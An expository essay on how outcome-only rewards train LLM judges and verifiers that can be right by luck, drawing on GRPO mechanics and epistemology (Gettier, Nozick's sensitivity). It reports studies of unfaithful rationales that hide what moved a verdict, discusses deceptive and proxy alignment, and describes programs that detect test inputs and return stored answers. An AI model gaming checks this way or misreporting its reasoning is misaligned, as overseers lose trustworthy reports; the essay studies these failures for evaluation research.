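# Outcome rewards and lucky correctness in trained judges and verifiers

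## How judges and verifiers are trained on verdicts

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the work of other language models. A judge is a model that reads one or more responses to a task and gives a verdict, such as that response A is better than response B or that a proof is correct. Many judges first write out their reasons, called the rationale. But training commonly rewards only the verdict, based on whether it matches a label from a person, another model or a test program. A judge can therefore be rewarded without checking what the task required it to check.

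*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a judge reaching the right verdict without checking the length. A user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product named Tips. One response exceeded the limit, while the other met it and had the heading "Under 100 Characters". OpenAI's o3-mini, a general-purpose model prompted to act as judge, chose the second response, as the human expert had. But the reasons the paper reproduces from its output praise the heading and the emoji, and none involves counting characters. The heading alone does not show that the advertisements met the limit.

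A judge's errors matter because its verdicts are used to score benchmarks, select answers and train other models. Researchers use judges to score benchmarks because human raters would be slow and expensive. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints the judge prompt from MT-Bench, an early benchmark of this kind. The prompt asks for a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. It also instructs the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses, so its writers evidently expected both to affect the verdict. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N candidate answers and the judge picks the one to keep. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports consistent improvements from this method, and from having a model revise its answer under a judge's guidance. Judges are used most heavily in training, where their verdicts become the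 reward for another model, the policy model, which learns to produce responses that the judge rates highly.

### Kinds of judge

Some judges give no reasons at all. To build a scalar reward model, developers attach a small output layer to a language model so that it returns a single number, r, for a whole response. They train it on pairs in which people preferred one response to the other, and minimise the quantity

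−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two responses get the same number, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred one leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. Training thus pushes the preferred response's number above the other's, and nothing in the output explains why it is higher.

A related design for tasks with a right answer, the outcome reward model, estimates at every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the solution will end up correct. In training, every token of a solution gets the same label, right or wrong. Lambert points out that this label depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning contains a mistake.

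A generative judge writes a rationale before its verdict. It may be a general model prompted to judge, like o3-mini above, or a model trained for judging, often called a generative reward model. Readers can inspect the rationale, but it may not accurately describe what actually produced the verdict.

A verifier is a judge that assesses only whether a solution, proof or program is correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. The verifier reports the faults it finds and scores the proof, and its scores help to train the model that writes the proofs. This is useful because a proof has no final answer that a program could compare with an answer key.

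### One training step

The usual way to train a generative judge comes from work on mathematical problem-solving. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on the final verdict as the dominant approach to training judges. GRPO and its variants are the usual algorithms.

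A training step starts with one example: a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response is better. The judge produces a group of judgments on this example, often eight. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the judgments differ in their reasons and verdicts. Each judgment then receives an outcome reward, which depends only on whether its verdict matches the label, not on the reasons it gives. *R-Align* (2026) states the standard rule, which gives a reward of 1 if the verdict and label match and 0 otherwise.

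GRPO next turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

A judgment has a positive advantage if it did better than its group and a negative one if it did worse. In the last part of the step, the algorithm updates the model's parameters to make each token of the judgment more likely in its context if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Two limits keep the change small. The algorithm stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved past a set margin in the intended direction, and it penalizes the model for moving far from a reference version of itself. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure for judges and states that all tokens of a judgment get the same advantage, which includes the tokens of the reasons.

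Suppose a judge in training samples eight judgments on the advertisements, with B as the correct verdict, and five of them choose B. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.625 × 0.375, about 0.484. A correct judgment therefore has an advantage of 0.375/0.484 = +0.77, and an incorrect one has −0.625/0.484 = −1.29. The judgments might have looked like this:

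| Judgment | How it reached its verdict | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Counted characters and found A over the limit | B | 1 | +0.77 |
| 4 | Trusted the heading "Under 100 Characters" | B | 1 | +0.77 |
| 5 | Guessed, then wrote reasons to fit | B | 1 | +0.77 |
| 6 | Counted correctly, but gave more weight to a phrase missing from B | A | 0 | −1.29 |
| 7 | Liked the hashtags in A | A | 0 | −1.29 |
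| 8 | Guessed, then wrote reasons to fit | A | 0 | −1.29 |

Judgments 1 and 5 receive the same advantage, so the update makes the counting in Judgment 1 and the invented reasons in Judgment 5 more likely, with the same coefficient. Judgment 6 counted correctly but erred in the weighing, and the update makes the correct count less likely along with the rest. Hong and colleagues describe this as a problem of credit, since a judge has to choose its criteria and then apply them, and a single number for the whole text gives no separate credit for the choice.

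The original formula in *DeepSeekMath* also divides each output's contribution by its length. A careful judgment of 300 tokens and a guess of 30 tokens therefore have equal weight overall, but each token of the guess has ten times the weight of a token in the careful judgment. Dr. GRPO, a later variant that Lambert discusses, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the table would then be +0.375 and −0.625, and the careful judgment and the lucky guess would still receive the same advantage.

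This applies to judgments within one group that share a verdict. Over many examples, training may still favor careful judgments over guesses, since careful judgments should be right more often, but we cannot tell from a single step whether it does.

When the verdicts in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the judge learns nothing. Trainers therefore look for examples that produce a mix of right and wrong verdicts. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, sampled eight judgments for each comparison and kept only the comparisons that the judge got right between two and six times. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting computation, but a judge guessing between two options at random would also get between two and six right about 93% of the time. A comparison can therefore be kept because it is hard and the judge sometimes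 works it out, or because the judge is guessing.

### Judges trained this way

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an early example, used GRPO to train judges of 3 and 7 billion parameters to score each of two answers from 1 to 10. A judgment gains 2 points if its scores rank the answers as the label does and loses 1.5 if they do not. It can gain up to 1.2 more if the scores are close to the labelled ones and the gap between them is at least as wide as the labelled gap. A final point is for putting the reasoning and the scores inside the right tags. All these terms depend only on the tags or the two scores, so the content of the reasoning does not directly affect the reward.

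The labels came from GPT-4, so training counted a verdict as correct when it agreed with GPT-4's. The larger JudgeLRM model still did well on PandaLM, a test set labeled by humans. Its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 75.05, against 67.98 for the same base model after ordinary supervised training. The score dropped to 71.34 when the researchers added a small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, whatever the reasoning contained.

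For computer programs, the labels can be generated automatically. In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, to compare two candidate programs and pick the one more likely to work. During training, the pick is checked with unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the expected one. In use, the judge has no tests and must rely on the problem and the code. The reward is 1 for a correct pick, 0.5 for an incorrect one and 0 for a badly formatted output. Normalisation cancels the effect of the half point when every judgment in a group is well formatted. In a group of eight such judgments with five correct, the advantages are again +0.77 for a correct pick and −1.29 for an incorrect one.

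On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, the program JURIST selected passed all tests on 84.7% of problems, compared with 76.0% for picking at random from the same candidates. On 63.4% of the problems every candidate passed, so no choice could be wrong. Problems with both passing and failing candidates are a better test of the judge. On these, JURIST chose a passing program 90.2% of the time, compared with 53.2% for random selection. The judge has clearly learned something that correlates with working code, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it traces what a program does or recognises the look of programs that tend to pass.

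JURIST also shows why the method is attractive. A full evaluation pass cost $0.23, against $62.85 to $106.48 for judges from Anthropic's Claude family under the same voting procedure, and on the hard problems JURIST matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 73.8%. Its training labels needed no human annotators. In other domains people have to supply the labels, but a preference between two answers is much cheaper to collect than a good written critique. Wang and colleagues assembled 164,062 comparisons to train their judge, and only 36,255 included human critiques.

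The reward also costs almost nothing to compute. Comparing a verdict with a label takes one line of code, whereas scoring a rationale takes a second model, which costs money and makes its own mistakes. Because the reward does not depend on the rationale, the judge cannot raise it by making the rationale more persuasive. Developers also don't have to write example rationales for the judge to imitate, because the judge produces its own during training and the labels determine which ones are rewarded.

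The labels sort by the final verdict. Chen and colleagues divide an evaluation into deciding which criteria matter, comparing the responses under each criterion, and combining the results into a preference, and they observe that a preference label directly supervises only the last step. A judge that has learned all three steps will score well on labelled comparisons, but a judge that has only learned which kinds of response usually win may also score well. The question is when training on verdicts produces the first kind of judge, and how to tell it from the second when both give the right answer.

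## What makes a correct verdict lucky

Philosophers studied the problem of being right by accident long before anyone trained a model to judge. In 1948, Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. His belief about the time is true, and he has a decent reason for it, since clocks are usually right. But he doesn't know what time it is, because the clock would have shown the same time whenever he looked.

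In 1963, when most philosophers held that knowledge is true belief with a good justification, Edmund Gettier published cases in which someone has a justified true belief but is right only by accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* retells one of them. Smith, waiting for a job interview, sees Nelson count ten coins into her own pocket and overhears the boss say that Nelson will get the job. Smith concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in her pocket. But the boss misspoke, Smith gets the job, and by chance she also has ten coins in her pocket. Her conclusion is true and she had good grounds for it, but those grounds concerned the wrong person.

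A verifier can reach a correct verdict by luck. Suppose a proof has an error in line nine. The verifier mistakes a valid step in line three for a division by zero and rejects the proof without examining line nine. The proof is incorrect, so the verdict matches the label and earns the full outcome reward.

### Lucky evidence and lucky verdicts

Some luck is compatible with knowledge. Suppose a bank robber's mask slips and the teller recognises him as the bank's president. She was lucky to see his face, but having seen it, she knows who the robber is. The philosopher Mylan Engel Jr. calls this evidential luck, in which a person is lucky to have the evidence but, given that evidence, it is no accident that their belief is true. In veritic luck, the belief is true only by accident, even given the evidence. Smith's luck is veritic, and Engel argues that only this kind is incompatible with knowledge.

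A verifier that tests a program on ten random inputs has evidential luck if one of them happens to be among the few that crash it. The crash is then strong evidence for its verdict that the program is faulty. A verifier that rejects the same program because of its untidy variable names has veritic luck, since many programs with untidy names work.

Hamid Vahid disputes that evidential luck is harmless. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person also lacks knowledge if she could easily have been without her justification. The entry replies that this would rule out the teller, who clearly knows even though she could easily have been looking at her cash drawer. The reply seems right for a single verdict. But Vahid's worry does apply to the judge as a whole, because a verifier that finds a crash by luck on one run will miss it on many others. Its acceptances therefore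 deserve much less trust than its rejections, which are well founded.

Lucky correctness is a form of veritic luck. A verdict is luckily correct if it is true but its basis does not reliably lead to true verdicts. The basis is whatever actually produced the verdict, such as a count of characters, a heading or a random choice between A and B. Its reliability is the share of its verdicts that would be true over some range of cases.

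The definition leaves open which cases to include and how large the share must be, and philosophers disagree about both. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Heller counts a true belief as lucky if it is false in even one of the relevant alternative situations. Duncan Pritchard counts it as lucky only if it is false in most of the nearby situations in which the person forms it in the same way. Suppose a judge always prefers the response with a heading, and that response is better nine times out of ten. The judge's correct verdicts are lucky by Heller's standard but not by Pritchard's. The right threshold for a judge depends on its use. One false verdict in ten may be tolerable when ranking chatbots, but it would make a library of checked proofs unreliable.

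Lucky correctness concerns only how a process produces verdicts and how often they are true, so the concept applies whether or not a language model has beliefs or knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) set out five philosophical definitions of knowledge and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who disagreed about which definition to use and whether language models can know anything.

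### Three kinds of lucky verdict

The simplest kind of lucky verdict is a correct blind guess. A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, so guessing adds a lot to its accuracy. If a judge checks 60% of comparisons flawlessly and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 80%, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) counts such guesses for two language models that could use tools to look up missing information. Each prompt fitted two hidden states of the world, and an answer that was right in one would be wrong in the other. The model could tell the two states apart only by fetching more evidence. In 64 cases that needed evidence, the models gave 21 answers without sufficient support, of which 11 were right by accident and 10 were wrong. So 54 answers were correct, but only 43 had sufficient support. When a control program detected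 the unsupported answers and requested the missing evidence, all 64 answers were correct and supported. These models were answering questions, not judging responses, but the same design would work for a judge.

A lucky verdict can also come from a shortcut cue, a feature that usually accompanies quality but isn't what makes a response good. The most familiar is length. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and compared them with the verdicts of twelve judges. People chose the longer response about 60% of the time, so a judge that only compared lengths would agree with them more often than chance. The judges chose it about 65% of the time. On overall quality, the gap between judges and people was 9.1 percentage points when one response was at least twice as long as the other, and almost zero when the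 lengths were close. Longer responses also differ in content, so these figures don't prove that length itself influenced the judges' verdicts.

Reliance on a shortcut cue is harder to detect than guessing. A judge that guesses gives different verdicts when asked repeatedly, whereas a judge that relies on length is perfectly consistent. Its accuracy also holds up as long as the test data contain the same correlation as the training data.

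The last kind involves a sound check in a setting where it could easily be fooled. Suppose a verifier accepts programs that pass a set of unit tests, which works well for ordinary programs, but most programs in one batch recognise the test inputs and return stored answers. The verifier happens to examine the one program that solves the task and correctly accepts it, though it would have accepted nearly all the others too. Philosophers discuss the same structure using the example of someone who correctly identifies a real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. They dispute whether this is the harmful kind of luck, because the check did work on the item examined. Still, anyone who relies on the verifier's acceptances in that batch will mostly be wrong.

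### Other faults that resemble luck

A lucky verdict is correct, but it often has the same source as an error. For example, a judge that follows headings will be right about some advertisements and wrong about others by the same method.

A judge is miscalibrated when its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right, which is a separate matter from whether its correct verdicts are lucky. A judge that guesses between two responses and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet all its correct verdicts are lucky. A verifier's verdicts can also be grounded when its calibration is bad, for example if it checks every line of a proof and is right 99% of the time but reports 70% confidence.

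Label noise can reward false verdicts. If an annotator marked the worse response as better, a judge that picks the worse one earns the reward, and a judge that checks properly loses it. Label errors are hard to distinguish from judges' mistakes. In the *PRIMEAPE* data, one annotator labelled each comparison and another person reviewed it. Mikhailov and colleagues found that in 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges all agreed on a verdict that the annotator had rejected. In most of these, the judges preferred one response where the annotator saw a tie. Some of the labels may be wrong or debatable, but the judges share biases, so their agreement doesn't show who was right.

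A judge that relies on a bad basis is deceptive only if it represents the right verdict, or its real reasons, and presents something else in order to mislead. Wang and colleagues nevertheless use the term "deceptive alignment" for reward models that predict the right label for the wrong reasons. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term more narrowly, for a hypothetical system that acts as if it had the goal its developers are training for while pursuing another. Such a system must have a goal that extends beyond the next training update, understand what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. A judge that follows headings meets none of these conditions.

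The same paper has a much better comparison, in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp during training, and nothing else does. A system that seeks to press the button and one that seeks to light the lamp then behave identically, so a reward for a lit lamp cannot distinguish them. In the paper's terms, a system that has learned such a substitute goal is "proxy-aligned". A judge that has learned to look for headings is similar, and it does not have to conceal anything.

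### The rationale and the basis

Researchers can read a judge's rationale but not the basis for its verdict, and the rationale may not describe that basis accurately. Either can be good when the other is bad. In the table, the judge correctly prefers advertisement B, which keeps to the 100-character limit, over A, which exceeds it. A good basis here is a check that responds to the length, and a good rationale gives true reasons that support the verdict.

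| | Good basis | Bad basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Good rationale** | Counts the characters and writes that A is too long | Follows B's heading, then writes that A is too long |
| **Bad rationale** | Counts the characters, then praises B's emoji | Follows B's heading and praises the heading |

Only the verdicts in the right-hand column are lucky. The most troublesome case is a judge that follows the heading and then writes that A is too long, because this rationale is true and relevant and would satisfy most readers. A judge that guesses and then writes a plausible case for its guess belongs in the same cell.

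The judge that counts and then praises the emoji resembles an expert with good judgment who explains it badly. An experienced referee may sense when a proof fails at the induction step, be right nearly every time, and still explain the flaw confusingly. The referee's verdicts aren't lucky, although a student who learned only from the explanations would be poorly taught.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared how often language models' actions succeeded with how often their explanations of those actions were right. In compiler optimisation, where the available measurements give little information about what makes a program fast, the models' actions succeeded more often than their explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In hyperparameter tuning (choosing settings such as the learning rate for training a model), where the measurements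 are more informative, the explanations were right more often than the actions succeeded, by 30 points. The explanations were equally coherent in both settings. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain, because the study covered only two domains and the 95% interval for the combined difference runs from 33 to 91 points. Chacón Sartori also suggests that the models may act on rules of thumb carried over from elsewhere. If those rules work reliably, the successes in compiler optimisation weren't lucky, even where the explanations were wrong.

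Some established measures of judges compare only rationales. *R-Align* defines "spurious correctness" as the share of decisions that match the label but have a rationale that conflicts with a reference judgment. Wang and colleagues measure how many of a human expert's reasons a judge also gives. A judge that counts characters but then praises the emoji scores badly on such measures, while one that follows the heading but then writes that A is too long scores well. These measures are useful for assessing explanations, but they identify lucky verdicts only to the extent that rationales reflect what produced the verdicts.

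### Persuasive rationales for wrong verdicts

*PRIMEAPE* shows that a rationale's support for a verdict is weak evidence that the verdict is correct. In part of the study, the judges wrote a rationale before each verdict, on criteria such as relevance, truthfulness and overall quality. Mikhailov and colleagues then used a language-inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another, to work out which response each rationale favoured. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the annotator's, the rationale still implied the judge's verdict 65.8% of the time.

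The pattern was even stronger among human readers, who saw a sample of rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu without the instruction or the responses, and named the preference each one expressed. When the judge's verdict was wrong by the annotator's label, they named the judge's verdict for 87% of the rationales and the annotator's preference for 2%. Someone who checks only whether the reasons support the conclusion would therefore approve most of these wrong verdicts, and would be no better at catching lucky ones.

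The content of the rationales was somewhat more informative. Rationales for wrong verdicts covered less of the annotators' reasoning, scoring 21 to 23 against 36 to 39 for correct verdicts. But this comparison requires human-written reasons for every item, which most training data lack.

These results don't show that the judges made up their reasons afterwards. A judge may reach a verdict for bad reasons and then report those reasons accurately. To find out whether a rationale reflects the actual basis for a verdict, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the verdict.

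### Tests of what moved the verdict

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether irrelevant labels affect judges' verdicts. It gave two judges 100 pairs of answers to explanatory questions, with invented dates that placed one answer in 2025 and the other in 1950. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and 42% of the time when it was dated 1950. The labels evidently affected many verdicts, but no rationale in the study mentioned them, and the judges instead cited clarity, fluency and completeness.

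A larger version with six judges, reported in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), found some exceptions. On explanatory questions, Google's Gemma 3 mentioned the dates in 46% of its rationales and Alibaba's Qwen3 in 57%, but the dates still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 percentage points. On short stories, the mentions fell to 0% and 5%, while the verdicts still shifted by about 30 points. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned a date. All six are older models, and each gave only a brief reason in an output format that listed the choice first, so the reason cannot have helped to produce the choice.

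Putting the evidence before the verdict may therefore tie the verdict more closely to the evidence. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this with five small judges. The judges compared two paraphrases of the same summary, one labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program. The researchers swapped the labels after the first verdict. Judges that gave only a verdict and an explanation changed their verdict in 76 to 85% of cases. Telling them to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made almost no difference. But when the judges first had to write notes with quoted passages, and then score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed their verdict in only 5 to 22% of cases. Part of this improvement may have come from these judges declaring more ties, which was the right answer here.

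Tapwal and colleagues also found that the explanations changed greatly under misleading labels even when the verdict stayed the same. They report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). That is surprisingly large for two explanations of the same choice, and the study gives no confidence intervals, so the finding that the explanations changed is more credible than the reported size of the change.

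Experiments on reasoning models, which write out a train of thought before answering, show more directly that earlier text can be part of the basis for an answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three such models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning. One inserted sentence gave a plausible-sounding reason to leave out Einstein. The expected item appeared in over 99% of lists without an insertion, but when a plausible reason was inserted, it appeared in 44% of lists from DeepSeek-R1 and in 7% and 14% from two Qwen3 models.

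The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. The larger Qwen3 model gave the inserted reason 71% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35% and the smaller Qwen3 model 14%. When the inserted reason was a hatred of humans, the rates were 18%, 5% and 1%. So the reasoning before the answer had affected the answer, but the models' later explanations were a poor guide to what had affected it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives similar evidence for judges. When a judge writes its reasoning first, it commits to a verdict in that reasoning, and the final verdict only repeats it.

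A rationale can also leave out part of the basis for a verdict without being false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to tests that count written reasoning as unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that changed the answer. They argue that a model's computation is spread over many components, so any short text has to leave things out. In their experiments, at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed the hint test. But for some models, more than half of these passed another test, which counts reasoning as faithful if making the model unlearn a single step of it changes the answer. They also found that hints can influence the answer partly through the written reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentions them.

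Zaman and Srivastava also argue, less convincingly, that single explanations are merely incomplete. When a hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, one model mentioned the hint in at least one of 16 attempts for nearly 90% of questions. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its attempts would reach about the same figure, since 1 − 0.87^16 is 0.89, and someone who reads one of its rationales would still miss the hint most of the time. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in a visual mark, further attempts hardly helped.

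Measurements of faithfulness are also uncertain. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that two methods of classifying the same reasoning texts gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the methods differed by 43 percentage points. Precise faithfulness rates therefore deserve little weight, but the large shifts in verdicts under irrelevant labels don't depend on classifying the reasoning.

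Some researchers examine the judge's activations, the numbers its network computes while it reads and writes, instead of its text. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) compares judges' stated verdicts with those of a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations. On one benchmark, the stated verdicts had an accuracy of 0.62 and the probe 0.91, while on another the figures were 0.52 and 0.55. A judge can therefore carry information about quality that its verdict doesn't reflect. But a successful probe doesn't show what the verdict was based on. To find that out, researchers have to edit the activations and see whether the verdict changes, as the same study did.

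### What a bad rationale can show

A bad rationale is some evidence that a verdict had a bad basis. Suppose that 70 of a judge's 100 correct verdicts are grounded and 30 are lucky, and that the judge writes a bad rationale for 20% of the grounded ones and 60% of the lucky ones. That makes 14 bad rationales for grounded verdicts and 18 for lucky ones, so a bad rationale raises the chance that the verdict was lucky from 30% to 56%, while a good one lowers it to 18%. If the judge wrote equally good rationales for both, reading them would not help identify the lucky verdicts. The persuasive rationales in *PRIMEAPE* suggest that some judges may come close to this.

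A flawed rationale is stronger evidence of a lucky verdict when it comes before the verdict and the verdict depends on it. Suppose a verifier rejects a proof after writing, mistakenly, that line three divides by zero. If it accepts the proof once someone deletes that sentence from its rationale, the misreading was part of the basis for the rejection, and the rejection was lucky even if line nine contains a real error. If it still rejects the proof, its basis was at least partly something else, possibly better.

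An omission in a rationale is weaker evidence that a correct verdict was lucky than a mistake the verdict depends on. The reasons quoted from o3-mini in the advertisement example never mention a character count, so the model probably relied on the heading, but a model can also respond to length without writing about it. One could test this by lengthening advertisement B past the limit, keeping its heading, and checking whether the judge still prefers it.

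## Whether the verdict would change if the answer were wrong

In 1981, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. The person who reads the stopped clock fails this condition, because she would have read the same time at any other hour. Changing an answer and asking the judge again tests whether the judge meets it.

Philosophers call the condition sensitivity. If p is a proposition and B(p) means that the person believes it, the condition is

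¬p □→ ¬B(p).

The boxed arrow means "if it were the case that ..., it would be the case that ...". To evaluate such a statement, philosophers usually imagine possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. They take the world most like ours in which p is false, and ask whether the person believes p there. Nozick added a companion condition, adherence:

p □→ B(p).

Adherence requires the person to believe p in slightly different circumstances where p is still true. Nozick himself called the first condition "variation", according to *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology*, and a belief that meets both conditions "tracks" the truth.

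Nozick later refined his condition to compare only cases in which the person forms the belief by the same method. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well, so she surely knows it. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was well, and she would still believe it. But she would then be relying on the family's word instead of her own sight, so Nozick excludes that case. If the grandson were ill and she looked at him, she would notice.

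Zhao (2025) shows in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives* that whether a belief counts as sensitive can depend on where the condition mentions the method. Suppose the grandmother's eyesight is so bad that she can't tell a sick person from a healthy one. If the grandson were ill, the family would still keep him away, so she would not form a false belief by looking at him. Her belief that he is well therefore counts as sensitive under one version of the condition. It fails another version, which depends on what she would believe if he were ill and she did look at him.

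To assess a judge, we have to show it a wrong answer and see whether its verdict changes. Asking whether it would have accepted the answer had it been wrong is not enough, because an earlier check may have kept wrong answers from reaching it. Suppose a careless verifier reads only programs that have already passed a test suite. If one of these programs had been faulty, the verifier would not have accepted it, but only because the suite would have stopped the program first.

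For a judge, p is "this answer is correct", and accepting the answer stands in for believing p. Sensitivity means that the judge would not accept a flawed copy of the answer. Adherence means that it would still accept the sound answer if the wording or layout were slightly different. A good judge needs both, since one that rejects everything is still sensitive and one that accepts everything is still adherent.

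### Why base rates give insensitive verdicts

A judge can be right most of the time without being sensitive. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) discuss a well-known legal example in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. A bus causes harm, and a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as one of the Blue Bus Company's. In a second version there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The probability that a Blue Bus vehicle was responsible is the same in both versions, but courts will base a finding on the witness's testimony and typically not on the market share.

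Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by sensitivity. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus. But Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses, so a court that relied on market share would still have found against it. They compare this to a lottery, where someone who knows only that the odds are a million to one doesn't know that her ticket lost, but someone who reads the winning numbers in the newspaper does, even if the chance of a misprint makes a loss equally probable in both cases.

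Machine learning has its own versions of the market-share evidence. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely reports it will almost always be right, even if its outputs are unrelated to who is ill. Similarly, a verifier that accepts every proof in a batch where 98% are valid is 98% accurate, but none of its acceptances is sensitive, because it would have accepted each proof even if the proof were invalid.

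A judge that prefers the longer answer works like the court that relies on market share. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of comparisons. A judge that always picks it is then as accurate as one that reads both answers and gets 70% of comparisons right. Now suppose that, wherever the longer answer was better, it is edited to contain errors that make it worse than the shorter one but leave its length unchanged. The first judge still picks the longer answer every time. The second picks the shorter answer about 70% of the time, if it judges the edited answers as well as the originals.

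Enoch and colleagues doubt that this difference matters, at least in courts, if both judges are right equally often. They imagine choosing between two criminal justice systems for one's children. One convicts only on sensitive evidence, and the other is less strict about evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, and regard preferring the first as a kind of fetishism.

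Enoch and Spectre distrust statistical evidence for a practical reason, which they adapt from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. Suppose 98% of the people at a stadium got in without paying, and the court convicts on that percentage alone. John will be found guilty whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. Michael Pardo has since argued that courts should care instead about safety, meaning whether a verdict could easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend their account against him and doubt that safety has much value in court.

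To rank a fixed set of answers that resemble the test data, a developer should use the more accurate judge, whatever its basis. But the accuracy of a judge that always picks the longer answer depends on the mix of answers. If writers start padding weak answers, so that the longer one is better only 30% of the time, that judge's accuracy falls to 30%, while a judge that reads the answers may stay near 70%. A model trained on the first judge's verdicts also gets the same reward for a long answer whether or not the answer is correct.

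### Objections from the theory of knowledge

Many philosophers have abandoned sensitivity as a condition for knowledge. Some of their objections matter much more than others for judges, and the most serious one for verifiers concerns mathematics.

A valid proof could not have been invalid, because its validity depends only on whether each step follows from earlier ones. On the standard analysis, a conditional with an impossible "if" part is automatically true, so a verifier that accepts a valid proof on the toss of a coin would count as sensitive. Nozick conceded that his condition can't apply to necessary truths, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*. For these he kept only adherence, which doesn't help here because a verifier that accepts every proof has perfect adherence.

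Melchior (2022), in *Précis on Knowing and Checking*, proposes also considering impossible worlds, so that we can ask what a verifier would have concluded if the valid proof had been invalid. *A Note on Knowing and Checking*, a reply to him, avoids impossible worlds by asking whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief in a different proposition. Some defenders of safety use a similar test.

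This problem is simpler to avoid with judges. A verifier judges whatever text someone submits, and the author could have submitted a different text, with a wrong sign or a missing case, so "The submitted proof is valid" is not a necessary truth. We can test whether the verifier's acceptance is sensitive by giving it a similar but flawed proof, such as a copy with one error, and checking whether it accepts that too.

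The result then depends on which neighbour we choose. Melchior makes the same point about everyday checking. Checking that Peter, rather than somebody else, cleaned the kitchen today is different from checking that he cleaned it today rather than on another day, and a method can be good for one and useless for the other. Similarly, a verifier may reject every copy with a wrong sign but accept every copy with a missing case. Its acceptance of the original is then sensitive to sign errors but not to missing cases.

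Sensitivity also conflicts with closure, the principle that if you know one thing and infer another that it implies, you know the second thing too. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, retells Saul Kripke's variation on the district of fake barns, in which none of the fakes are red. A visitor sees a red barn. Her belief that it is a red barn is sensitive, because a fake would not have looked red to her. But her belief that it is a barn is not, because if it hadn't been a barn, it would have been a fake in another colour and she would still have been fooled. So Nozick's original condition has the absurd result that she can know it is a red barn but not that it is a barn.

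Some philosophers answer that the visitor infers "it is a barn" from "it is a red barn", and that she could not have made this inference if she had been looking at a fake. This removes the conflict. But as Alspector-Kelly notes, both of her beliefs then pass the test, even though she has no idea that colour matters and seems to know neither.

A failure of closure is awkward for a theory of knowledge, but for judges it can accurately describe what a check leaves out. In Fred Dretske's example, a zoo visitor looking from the path can tell a zebra from a rhino but not from a disguised mule, even though being a zebra implies not being a disguised mule. Unit tests have the same limitation, because they catch ordinary faults but not programs that return stored answers. Someone who relies on the tests has to check for stored answers separately, even though "this program works" implies that it isn't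 a fake. Melchior also considers closure failures less of a problem for checking than for knowing.

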